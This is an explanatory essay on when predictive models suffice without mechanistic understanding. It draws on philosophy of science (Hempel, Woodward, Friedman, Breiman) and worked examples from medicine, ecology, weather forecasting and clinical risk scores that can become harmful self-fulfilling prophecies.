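# Prediction without mechanistic understanding: when a forecast is enough and when an explanation is needed

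## Predicting, intervening and explaining

People use models to infer things they have not observed about a system, such as a patient, a storm or a computer program. Some models represent the system's parts and what those parts do. A black-box model relates the system's inputs to its outputs without representing what happens in between. Black-box models can forecast very well, and people often improve a system without knowing why the change works. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether this kind of success amounts to understanding. For doctors and engineers the question is practical, because finding out how something works takes time and money, and they have to decide when they can do without it.

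Most drivers manage without understanding how their cars work. The example came up on the discussion forum LessWrong, in an argument under a short post by sbenthall. *prediction and capacity to represent* (2014) claimed that anyone who predicts an agent must be able to represent its internal structure. One reader objected that people know when birds will migrate while knowing nothing about the insides of birds. Another, IlyaShpitser, wrote that prediction needs only a good statistical model of the observations. Richard_Kennaway answered that this holds only for someone who never interacts with the agent, since interacting means intervening, and intervening takes a causal model. ChristianKl accepted the point but held that a causal model of which inputs give which outputs is enough. Kennaway could not see how such a model could fail to be a model of the internals too, right or wrong, and asked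 for an example. Wes_W gave the example of a car, claiming not to know how cars work and adding that "almost nothing my car does can surprise me". Wes_W knew that pressing the gas pedal makes the engine go and that things break if nobody changes the oil, but could not have built or repaired an engine, or identified more than its most obvious parts.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The people in that thread were talking about three different kinds of knowledge. The first is knowing which things occur together. Statisticians write this as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X is observed while the system runs as usual. The second is knowing what an action does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised the notation P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y when somebody sets X from outside the system. The causal effect of X is the difference that setting it makes to Y. The third is knowing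 the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system, what they do and how they fit together to produce its behaviour.

The two probabilities can differ widely, as a barometer illustrates. Suppose that air pressure falls sharply on one day in five, that a storm follows on 70 per cent of those days and on 5 per cent of the rest, and that the needle always moves with the pressure. Then P(storm | needle low) is 0.7, and watching the needle is enough to forecast quite well. Now suppose that a farmer who wants rain pushes the needle down by hand every morning. This does not change the air pressure, so storms come at their ordinary rate, and P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. More readings from an untouched barometer would not correct the farmer's mistake, because the readings were already accurate.

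Air pressure misleads the farmer because it both moves the needle and brings the storm. In medicine, a factor that influences both the treatment given and the outcome is called a confounder, and it distorts the apparent effect of the treatment. Suppose half of 200 patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 30 per cent die with the drug and 40 per cent without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. There will then be 25 deaths among the 100 treated patients and 16 among the 100 untreated, so the drug will appear harmful. Yet 17.5 per cent of all patients would have died if the doctors had treated everyone, and 25 per cent if they had treated no one. These corrected figures weight the death rates for severe and mild cases by each group's share of all patients. They are right only if severity is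 the sole confounder and is recorded. Doctors can seldom be sure of that, which is one reason for assigning treatments at random in trials.

That correction doesn't refer to what the drug does inside the body. The driver similarly knows P(Y | do(X)) for the pedals and next to nothing about the engine. Kennaway's doubt is partly justified, since knowing what the pedals do rules out some accounts of what is under the bonnet. But many accounts remain possible, because cars with quite different gearboxes can respond alike to the same pedals, and a person who knows only the pedals cannot choose among them. That knowledge hardly amounts to a model of the internals.

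Wes_W's forum comment acknowledged that unusual one-off problems still called for someone who knew the car's internal structure, and that the example was perhaps unfair because manufacturers design cars for laypeople to use. The second qualification is important. Engineers work hard to make a brake pedal respond the same way every day, in wet or dry conditions, whereas a doctor who knows only what a drug did last year is relying on a regularity in the human body that nobody engineered.

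### Hempel's symmetry thesis

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), the most influential account of scientific explanation in the last century, treated prediction and explanation as the same kind of reasoning. It held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a statement of the particular conditions. Its opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands, leaving the mercury more room. Then the mercury heats up and expands much more than the glass. Both the drop and the rise can be deduced from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). It requires that the conclusion follow from the premises,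 that the deduction need at least one law, and that the premises be true and testable by observation or experiment.

None of these requirements depends on whether the event has happened yet. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction differ only in what people know first. People explain an event when they know it happened and then find the premises, and they predict it when they derive it from the premises before it occurs. An explanation is therefore inadequate unless its premises, taken into account in time, "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon". Saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed does not meet this standard, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

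The thesis makes two claims, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction and that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation. Critics attacked both. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. Often the only good evidence that the fatigue was severe enough to cause the collapse is the collapse itself, so nobody could have used the explanation as a forecast. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, replied that the thesis concerns what people could have predicted if they had known the premises in time, which they did not in this case. The reply is logically sound, but the thesis then loses most of its value to an engineer, because it could be true even if engineers could explain every collapse afterward but never predict one.

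Scriven's other well-known case is paresis, a brain disease that only people who have had syphilis develop. A doctor can therefore explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the infection should have predicted that this patient would not. A defender of the thesis can say that the infection is only part of the explanation, just as buying a ticket is only part of why somebody won the lottery. That seems right about complete explanations, but doctors often act on incomplete ones, and curing syphilis prevents paresis whether or not anyone can predict which patients would have developed it.

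The claim that predictions are potential explanations fared worse, and Hempel himself gave up its general form. He wrote that a statistician can use past figures to forecast next month's male births, marriages or traffic deaths in the United States without offering "even a low-level explanation" of them. He thought this was because the reasoning included no general law, but other cases suggest that adding one would not have made the forecasts explanatory.

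Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* collects the counterexamples that became standard. If it were a law that a storm follows every sharp drop in a barometer, the storm could be deduced from the law and the reading, but the reading would not explain the storm. Long before Newton, sailors could forecast high water from the position and phase of the moon. With a strict enough version of their rule, they could have built deductions that met every formal requirement for an explanation, but they had no idea why the water rose. Sylvain Bromberger supplied the example of a flagpole. When the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ, and deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height seems to explain it. The same law gives h = s tan θ, so the pole's height can be deduced from the shadow just as rigorously, but hardly anyone thinks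 that the shadow is the reason the pole is that tall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* retells another example, invented by Wesley Salmon, in which a prediction rests on an irrelevant fact. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them regularly, so John Jones will not become pregnant. The generalisation has no exceptions and the deduction is valid, so the prediction is certain to come true, but the pills are not the reason he won't become pregnant.

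The obvious problem with these arguments is that they leave out causes. Hempel knew the flagpole case, in a version with the angle at which an observer sees the pole, and agreed that nobody would say the geometry explains the height. But he doubted that people can change the angle by changing the pole and not the reverse. He argued that if the observer stays put, any change in the angle brings a change in the pole, so neither has a better claim to be the one that people control. The distinction between observing and setting shows what is wrong with this argument. Someone who changes the angle by sawing a piece off the pole has intervened on the pole. Intervening on a shadow means changing it by some means other than changing the pole, such as switching on a floodlight, which shrinks the shadow but leaves the pole as tall as it was. Likewise, pushing the needle down does not bring a storm,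 and taking away John Jones's pills changes nothing.

### What an explanation adds

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation lets people answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions about how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on the factors the explanation cites. With the sun at 45 degrees, making a pole ten feet shorter would shorten its shadow by ten feet, but shortening the shadow in some other way would not change the pole. The generalisation behind such answers has to be invariant, which means that it continues to hold under some range of interventions, possibly a narrow one. It need not be a law without exceptions. This is an advantage over the deductive-nomological model, since many useful generalisations in biology and economics have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example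 of Mendel's rule that each of two forms of a gene has an even chance of passing into a sperm or egg cell, which some genes violate.

Explanation in this sense comes in degrees, and a better explanation can predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried, as a case Hempel took from Galileo shows. Gunners had learned by firing their cannon that a shot carries farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Because they set the elevation themselves, they already knew the result of an intervention. Galileo derived the same fact from his laws of motion. In modern notation, and ignoring the air, the range is (v² / g) sin 2θ, where v is the speed of the shot, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the elevation, and this is greatest when θ is 45 degrees. The derivation also implies that shots aimed equally far above and below 45 degrees, such as at 60 and 30 degrees, land at the same distance.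 The gunners could have discovered this by trial, but Galileo could predict it without one. He remarked that perhaps nobody had ever observed it.

Other philosophers think an explanation needs more than a pattern of dependence. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver based their account in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) on biology. A neuroscientist who explains how one nerve cell signals to another describes the vesicles, transmitter molecules and receptors, what each does, and in what order. Craver and David Kaplan later developed this requirement into a test for models in neuroscience. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components. Craver gives the example of a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding their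 logarithms as lengths along two marked sticks. It produces the same answers as a person but doesn't explain how most people multiply.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, apply that test to social simulations that use large language models to simulate people. A modeller who gets such a simulation to reproduce, say, a pattern of behaviour on social media has shown one way the pattern could arise, but not that it arises that way among real people. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers often support their simulations by asking human judges whether the output is believable, which doesn't show this either. They also write that models without the relevant causal structure "cannot be used to test counterfactual scenarios". That claim is too strong, since Wes_W has no model of the engine but can still say what would have happened if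 the brake had gone down. They draw the line in a much better place a little later, where they allow that checking against observed outcomes may be enough for situations that people have tested or can test, and require mechanisms only for novel interventions.

On Woodward's account, Wes_W can explain why the car sped up, though not deeply. A mechanic can explain it better, because the mechanic can also say what would have happened if the fuel hose had been split. A mechanist would say that Wes_W has only described the behaviour that needs explaining. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an "explanation", but they agree that Wes_W can predict only what pressing the pedals will do, while the mechanic can predict what will happen if someone changes the parts.

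### Whether prediction and control are enough

Even if all of this is true, there is a serious case that users need only prediction and control from a model. Scientists can test an account of hidden parts only through what it implies for observation and experiment, so the account earns credit only by predicting. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation is important because of its predictive force, which lets people anticipate new events and to some extent control them. Accounts of hidden parts are also often wrong when the predictions are right. ChristianKl gave drugs as an example. Companies usually look for a molecule that binds a particular protein in a particular pathway, but a trial that shows the drug works does not show that it works through that pathway. Kennaway called such a success luck, and a poor reason for thinking that nobody needs to model the internals. ChristianKl replied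 that every success involves luck, since more than nine in ten candidates fail in trials, and favored moving money from the study of pathways into better ways of measuring what drugs do.

How good that advice is depends on how many successful drugs owe their success to a correct account of the pathway, a number neither of them could supply. A trial also tests only the molecules that somebody has put forward. Even a mistaken theory of the disease may have helped to pick those molecules from the millions available, and measurement cannot entirely replace theory in making that choice.

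The view that good prediction is enough is hardest to defend where nobody has yet made the relevant observation. Its defenders may reply that if knowing the mechanism helps in an untried case, it does so by improving predictions, so their standard already includes that benefit. They are right, and this settles much of the dispute, but someone who must act in a new situation still needs a reason to trust a model that has no record there. That reason could be, for example, a tested account of the mechanism or a long record in situations that seem similar, and sometimes the record is the stronger reason.

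### Opaque models and unknown mechanisms

The phrase "black box" can mean that someone doesn't know how a system works or that they can't follow a model's calculations, and people often confuse the two. A model is opaque when nobody can follow its calculations. The sailors' rule for the tides was easy to follow, although the mechanism behind it was unknown. By contrast, engineers can train a large neural network to imitate a physical simulation because the network runs faster, and that network is opaque even though they wrote every equation in the simulation themselves. Simulated crowds that run on language models have both problems, since nobody can fully trace how the language model arrives at a reply and nobody knows whether people arrive at theirs in a similar way.

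An opaque model and a poorly understood disease call for different remedies. A hospital that replaces an opaque model with a short sum of points can see why a patient received a high score, but it learns nothing new about the disease. If the score counts previous admissions, staff can see how much those added to the total, but they still don't know whether preventing an admission would help the patient. Similarly, biologists who work out the mechanism of the disease don't make the opaque model's arithmetic any easier to follow.

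Testing a forecast requires neither sort of insight. The usual method is to build the model on some cases and compare its forecasts for other, held-out cases with what happened. Suppose a model gave five held-out patients chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 of returning to hospital within a month, and the patient at 0.8 and one of the two at 0.4 returned. Discrimination is how well the model ranks such cases. Its common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random case with the outcome ranks above a random case without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two patients returned and three did not, which makes six pairs. The returning patient at 0.8 ranks above all three who did not return, while the one at 0.4 ranks above one of them, ties with one and ranks below one. The AUC is therefore 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Calibration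 is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so of a large number of patients at 0.4, about 40 per cent should return. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all five probabilities leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but it lowers the expected number of returns from 2.3 to 1.15, when two patients actually returned.

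## Forecasting an outcome that the forecast does not change

People need explanations least when they cannot affect what they are forecasting. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work wants to know whether it will rain, which the umbrella does not affect. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) used this example to distinguish decisions that need only a forecast from decisions that require knowing a causal effect. They thought economists had studied causal effects at length but neglected the many decisions that depend on a forecast.

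Their rule concerns a person who chooses an action A, faces an outcome Y, and receives a payoff π that depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dA = ∂π/∂A + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂A)

The prediction term, ∂π/∂A, is the value of the action if the outcome doesn't change. An umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance in the sun, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The causal term, (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂A), is the value the action has because it changes the outcome. This term is zero for umbrellas because they don't affect rain. For a policymaker considering paying for a rain dance during a drought, the prediction term is zero, because the dance is useless except for bringing rain, and its value depends on whether rain dances work. A forecast can help with this decision too, since nobody would pay for a dance with a storm already on the way, but only the umbrella decision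 can be made from a forecast alone.

If carrying the umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting wet is 5, carrying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above one in five. A low barometer reading, which indicates a 70 per cent chance of a storm, is therefore reason enough to take it.

### Hip and knee replacements

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the rule to hip and knee replacements for osteoarthritis. About 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, have one of these operations each year. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year benefits little. Here A is the operation and Y is how long the patient lives, so this is an umbrella decision if the operation doesn't change Y.

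In a sample of 7.4 million Medicare beneficiaries, 98,090 had the operation in 2010. Of these, 1.4 per cent died within a month of surgery and another 4.2 per cent died in the rest of the year. That is about the usual death rate for people on Medicare, so on average the operations look sensible. Kleinberg and colleagues then fitted a model to 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims from before the surgery, and tested it on the other 32,695. Among the 1 per cent the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5 per cent died between one and twelve months after the operation. (The paper's text gives 56 per cent, but only the 43.5 per cent in its table fits its statement that this group had a tenth of all the futile operations.) Among the riskiest 10 per cent, 24.2 per cent died in the same period.

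They next simulated giving the riskiest tenth's operations to patients with a middling risk of death who qualified for the operation but had not had it. Scaled up to all of Medicare, the swap would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone the operation for 38,533 people who would have lived, because even in the riskiest tenth about three patients in four survived the year. The total number of operations stays the same, so the swap is still a gain overall if all survivors benefit equally, but the gain goes to different patients from the ones who wait.

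The patients most likely to die might also have had the most to gain from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of this in visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections, and found no significant difference by predicted risk. They acknowledge what seems a more serious problem, that some of the operations may have followed a fracture. A patient with a broken hip cannot wait a year to see whether they will survive, and the operation was hardly futile if they lived ten more months. The researchers also left out deaths in the first month because the surgery may have caused some of them. It may have caused or prevented a few later deaths too. This later effect is probably small here, but they assume it is zero.

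Doctors who prescribe antibiotics face a similar decision, since the patient either has a bacterial infection or doesn't before the doctor prescribes anything. In *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, the payoff is α for every bacterial infection treated minus β for every prescription written. Nobody knows how large α and β should be, so the study looks for prescribing rules that treat the same number of bacterial infections with fewer prescriptions, which is an improvement whatever the values of α and β. Hospitals also use risk scores to choose treatments that do affect survival, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that an accurate score can then harm patients.

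### Why a false model can forecast better

An umbrella decision uses only the model's forecast, so the model can be wrong about everything else. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression that estimates one coefficient at 1 ± 0.001 and another at 4 ± 10. The 4 is unbiased, but it is so uncertain that a forecaster would probably do better to shrink it or leave the variable out. Their model of deaths after surgery did this automatically with the lasso, which minimises the error on the training data plus a penalty of λ times the total size of the coefficients. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. To choose λ, they divided the training data into ten parts and tested which value best predicted each part when they fitted the model to the other nine.

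Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains why this helps by splitting the expected squared error of a forecast for a new case:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter in the outcome that would remain with a perfect model. Bias is how far off the forecast is on average, across all the samples that could have been used to fit the model. Variance is how much the forecast varies from one such sample to the next. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, whereas a forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance.

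Suppose an outcome depends on two independent predictors, each with a variance of 1, the second predictor has a coefficient of 0.1, and the noise variance is also 1. Leaving out the second predictor adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected error. Estimating its coefficient from n observations adds about 1/n. With 50 observations that is 0.02, so the incomplete model forecasts better, but with 1,000 it is only 0.001 and the full model does better. The two models perform equally well at about 100 observations. Shmueli gives a general condition for the incomplete model to forecast better, which in this case is approximately σ² > nβ², where σ² is the noise variance and β the missing coefficient. The incomplete model is therefore more likely to forecast better when the data are noisy, the missing effect is small or the sample is small. Correlation between the predictors also favours it, because the remaining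 predictors partly capture the effect of the missing one.

The incomplete model would mislead anyone who wanted to intervene, because it wrongly implies that changing the second predictor does nothing. A forecast can also rest on a theory that is entirely wrong. Shmueli's example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe. Navigators kept using it long after astronomers had abandoned it.

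*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) cites a theorem by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery that no probability forecast has a better expected score than the one from the process that generated the data. The theorem holds for any proper score, meaning one on which forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they really believe. A model with the right equations can therefore have a worse expected score than a rival only if somebody has to estimate its parameters or turns it into a forecast badly. Ecologists have argued over a case that involves both problems.

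### Simulated animal populations

In 2013 Charles Perretti, Stephan Munch and George Sugihara published *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*. They generated data from four population models, so they knew the exact mechanism, and then fitted the correct model to each dataset by a standard Bayesian method. The fitted models forecast worse than methods that used no population equations. One such method, state-space reconstruction, searches the record for past stretches that resemble the latest one and forecasts from what followed them.

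The simplest of the four was the logistic model, N(t+1) = r N(t) (1 − N(t)/K), where N is the population size, r its growth rate and K the carrying capacity. Perretti and colleagues set r at 3.7, which makes the population chaotic. Two populations that follow the equation exactly, one starting at 0.40 of K and the other at 0.41, are at 0.53 and 0.83 of K ten steps later. Perretti and colleagues also added small random disturbances to the population and errors of around 20 per cent to the counts. They fitted the model to the first 50 steps of each series and tested it on the next 50.

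In *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, Hartig and Dormann (2013) traced the failure to the fitting procedure. After a few steps, a chaotic model with the right growth rate, r, is as far from the data as one with the wrong growth rate. The procedure therefore yields a lower r, at which the population is stable, and treats the fluctuations in the data as counting errors. Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 steps into ten pieces of five and gave each piece its own starting value, so that small errors had no time to grow. On 50 simulated series, this made the estimates of r nearly unbiased. The short-range forecasts were also better than those that Perretti and colleagues had reported for the model-free methods. But Hartig and Dormann tested this approach only on the logistic model, and they compared their errors with the published figures without running the rival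 methods.

They also noticed that even the true model with the true parameters did badly at long range. If the population varies around its mean with a standard deviation of σ, always forecasting the mean gives a typical error of σ. A trajectory from the true model varies just as much, and after a while it is unrelated to the real population, so its typical error is √2 σ, or 41 per cent more. It is therefore better to average many trajectories, each with its own random disturbances, than to use a single one as the forecast. At long range the average equals the mean, and the spread of the trajectories shows how uncertain the forecast is.

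Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *The "true model" myth*, replied that ecologists never have the true model. This time they generated the data from a variant of the logistic model in which the ratio of population to carrying capacity (N/K) is raised to a power θ, which they set at 4. They then used Hartig and Dormann's method to fit the ordinary logistic model, in which θ is 1. The estimates were again biased toward stability, even without counting errors, and the forecasts were much worse than those from state-space reconstruction. They considered the logistic model a reasonable approximation, which is debatable. At half the carrying capacity, crowding cuts growth per head by half in the logistic model, but by only 6 per cent in the model that produced the data. Still, an ecologist with 50 noisy counts might not be able to tell which curve was right. Another reply, *Why preferring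 parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, points out that statistical checks can show when a fitted mechanism is failing, while model-free forecasts come with no measure of their reliability, although testing them on held-out data partly provides one.

In studies of disease forecasting, too, neither statistical nor mechanistic models are consistently better. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, each of 14 models, some statistical and some mechanistic, was the best at some point and the worst at another. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, three mechanistic models beat a purely statistical one at every forecast range from one to six months ahead.

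Perretti and colleagues recommended model-free forecasting partly to meet the demand for forecasts in ecosystem management. But a manager who sets catch limits changes the number of fish, which brings back the causal term. Boettiger simulated a manager who could count bass and cormorants but not the herring that both of them eat. One model forecast the bass and cormorants accurately well into the future, yet the best policy under that model achieved only 38 per cent of the attainable benefit, while the best policy under a model with much worse forecasts achieved nearly all of it. Because the stocks would decline just as the accurate model predicted, a manager using it would see no reason to doubt it. Boettiger doesn't claim to know how often this happens outside simulations.

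### Learned weather models

People who check tomorrow's weather forecast can't change the weather. Meteorologists have a much better mechanistic model than ecologists do. Since the 1950s they have used numerical weather prediction, in which a computer divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions will change. A learned weather model is usually a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at a given moment. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) lists early examples from 2023, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts built its own, AIFS, and was among the first to use such a model operationally.

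The learned models can now forecast more skilfully than physics-based models, according to *WP-MIP* (2026), which describes a comparison project that the World Meteorological Organization supports. The project is collecting forecasts from physics-based, learned and hybrid models in one database so that many groups can evaluate them. The learned models also need far less computing power to run. These advantages seem to be enough for somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

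It is less clear that these models have learned how weather works. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly judge them by their average error at each point on the map, which doesn't guarantee forecasts that obey the laws of physics. For example, suppose a storm will drop 10 units of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. Forecasting 5 units for each town gives a total squared error of 50 every time. Picking one town gives 0 half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 100. The hedged forecast scores better, even though it describes weather that will not happen. The paper therefore introduces tests of whether forecasts conserve the quantities they should and have realistic structure at different scales.

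Physics also enters most learned models through their training data, which is mainly reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that physics-based models produce with the help of observations. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) describes this as an indirect blend of the two approaches. The success of these models therefore shows that forecasters can make a forecast without using the equations, but not that meteorology could have done without them. A model that has never used reanalysis would be a cleaner test. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) cites one candidate, AIFS-DOP (June 2026), which makes medium-range forecasts from observations alone.

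The physics-based models are not purely mechanistic either. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) notes that they contain adjustable approximations and systematic biases, and that their builders also tune them to score well. It recommends the same checks for physics-based and machine-learning models.

DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a similar success in an international test of protein structure prediction. It predicted the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, with about 90 per cent average overlap with the shapes that experimenters had found. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, quote Greg Bowman, who directs the protein simulation project Folding@home, complaining that AlphaFold doesn't explain how proteins fold. He also wanted to know how folded proteins move and how to design drugs that switch them off. A biologist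 who needs only the shape can ignore the complaint, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't change it.

### Friedman and Breiman

Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for judging theories by their predictions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had complained that economists make plainly untrue assumptions about firms, such as that they calculate how to maximise profit. Friedman answered that the realism of a theory's assumptions doesn't matter as long as the theory predicts what it is meant to predict. In his example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls, so someone who assumed that he knew it would predict his shots well, even though he has never seen the formulas.

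Paul Samuelson objected in 1963 that a theory's assumptions are among its own consequences, so a theory with false assumptions has already made some false predictions. This is correct but does little to weaken Friedman's position, which requires success only in predicting the phenomena the theory is for. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a better objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), using the example of buying a used car. A road test covers only a few trips, so the state of the engine is further evidence about how the car will perform on the rest. Opening the bonnet would be pointless if the buyer already knew how the car would perform on every future trip. Friedman could reply that a long enough test is sufficient. That is probably true for tides or tomorrow's rain, but economists rarely get so long a test under such steady conditions.

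Leo Breiman made a similar case to statisticians in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Most of his colleagues, he wrote, assumed that a simple random process had produced their data, then drew conclusions about nature from its coefficients. If that process matched nature poorly, the conclusions could be wrong, and the usual tests of fit were too weak to reveal the mismatch. He preferred to treat the process as unknown and judge methods by their accuracy on new data. Shmueli quotes Breiman's remark that predictive models are sometimes complex "to capture small nuances that improve predictive accuracy". This fits the arithmetic of the missing predictor, where even a coefficient of 0.1 is worth estimating with enough data.

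David Cox, in a comment published with Breiman's paper, objected that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in their data, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used X-rays 10 per cent less. That is a question about an intervention, and testing a model's accuracy on held-out patients doesn't answer it. Bradley Efron's more basic objection was that the point of science is to look inside black boxes. Breiman believed that accurate models also gave better information about nature. But he stressed that many quite different models can forecast the same data about equally well. If so, nobody can use accuracy alone to decide which model to believe. His argument is strongest when people need only a forecast and don't have to make that decision.

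### Checking a forecast

A high score is not enough to show that a forecast of this sort can be trusted. *4Cast Lab* (2026) reports a simulation that compared several models' forecasts of series of 300 observations, 60 of them kept for testing. In two of the designs the series was a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, and no model can beat repeating the last value. Yet the chosen model's median R² on the test data was at least 0.84 in every design. R² measures the improvement over forecasting the mean, and a random walk moves so far from its mean that almost any forecast that follows the last value gets a high R². It is more useful to compare the forecast with the last value or, for weather, with the average for the time of year.

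The test data should also come from a later period than the data used to build the model, and nobody should use them to choose among models. Researchers often skip even the simpler step of testing on new data. Shmueli and a colleague reviewed 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals. Of the 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, only seven had built or tested a predictive model properly. Kleinberg and colleagues did set aside a third of their patients for testing, but all the patients, including those, had surgery in 2010. Their test shows that the model works for other patients from that year, but not how well it would have worked in 2011.

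How much calibration matters depends on the decision. A hospital that can perform a fixed number of operations needs only to rank its patients correctly. But someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above one in five needs accurate probabilities. If the forecaster says 15 per cent whenever the true chance is 30, that person will leave the umbrella at home on days when they should take it, even if the forecasts rank the days correctly.

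Stability is harder to establish, because past data can show only that conditions have been steady so far. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* warns that a formula fitted to the early part of an epidemic can forecast well during a lockdown and fail once the government lifts it. A forecast error that has stayed level for years is good evidence of stability, but a learned weather model with such a record may still have to forecast a storm more extreme than any in its training data. It also helps to watch for changes in how people record the data. American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so anyone still using a model built on claims from 2010 would have had to translate its variables, even if the patients had not changed.

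## Using a risk score to decide who gets treatment

Doctors usually forecast an outcome because they hope to change it. A risk score uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance of an event such as a heart attack or death within six months. Researchers derive the score from the records of past patients, many of whom were receiving treatment at the time. It therefore estimates what will happen to a new patient if doctors keep treating such patients as they did before. That estimate may no longer hold once doctors use the score to decide whom to treat, because they may then treat such patients differently.

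A treatment policy is a rule for deciding who gets which treatment. As van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues point out in *From algorithms to action* (2024), a score's accuracy under the old policy doesn't show how patients will fare under a new one. A larger dataset or a more flexible model only makes predictions under the old policy more precise. The usual warning that correlation is not causation doesn't quite cover this problem, because the score is not one of the variables in the records, which date from before anyone used it.

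Many non-causal risk scores are still useful for deciding who gets treatment. Doctors often give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If such a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, giving it to 100 people with a 20 per cent risk prevents five heart attacks, and giving it to 100 people with a 4 per cent risk prevents one. A doctor who knows each patient's risk without the drug, and the drug's average effect from a trial, can then tell who will gain most. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, are therefore right that it is an overstatement to say any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful.

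The danger is greater when doctors withhold treatment because the predicted outcome is poor. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a 2025 paper by van Amsterdam and other colleagues, gives the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer. The score is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. But a poor outlook with treatment doesn't show that the treatment is futile, because the outlook without it may be much worse.

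### Withholding radiotherapy from the wrong patients

The paper's main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients expected to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a score that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

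Some invented survival rates show what happens next:

| Tumour | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Six-month survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 65% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 25% |

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When the hospital treated them all, 70 with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones survived, or 120 of the 200 (60 per cent). The score correctly gives the two groups survival chances of 0.7 and 0.5. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 25 with fast ones do, so overall survival falls to 95 of the 200 (47.5 per cent).

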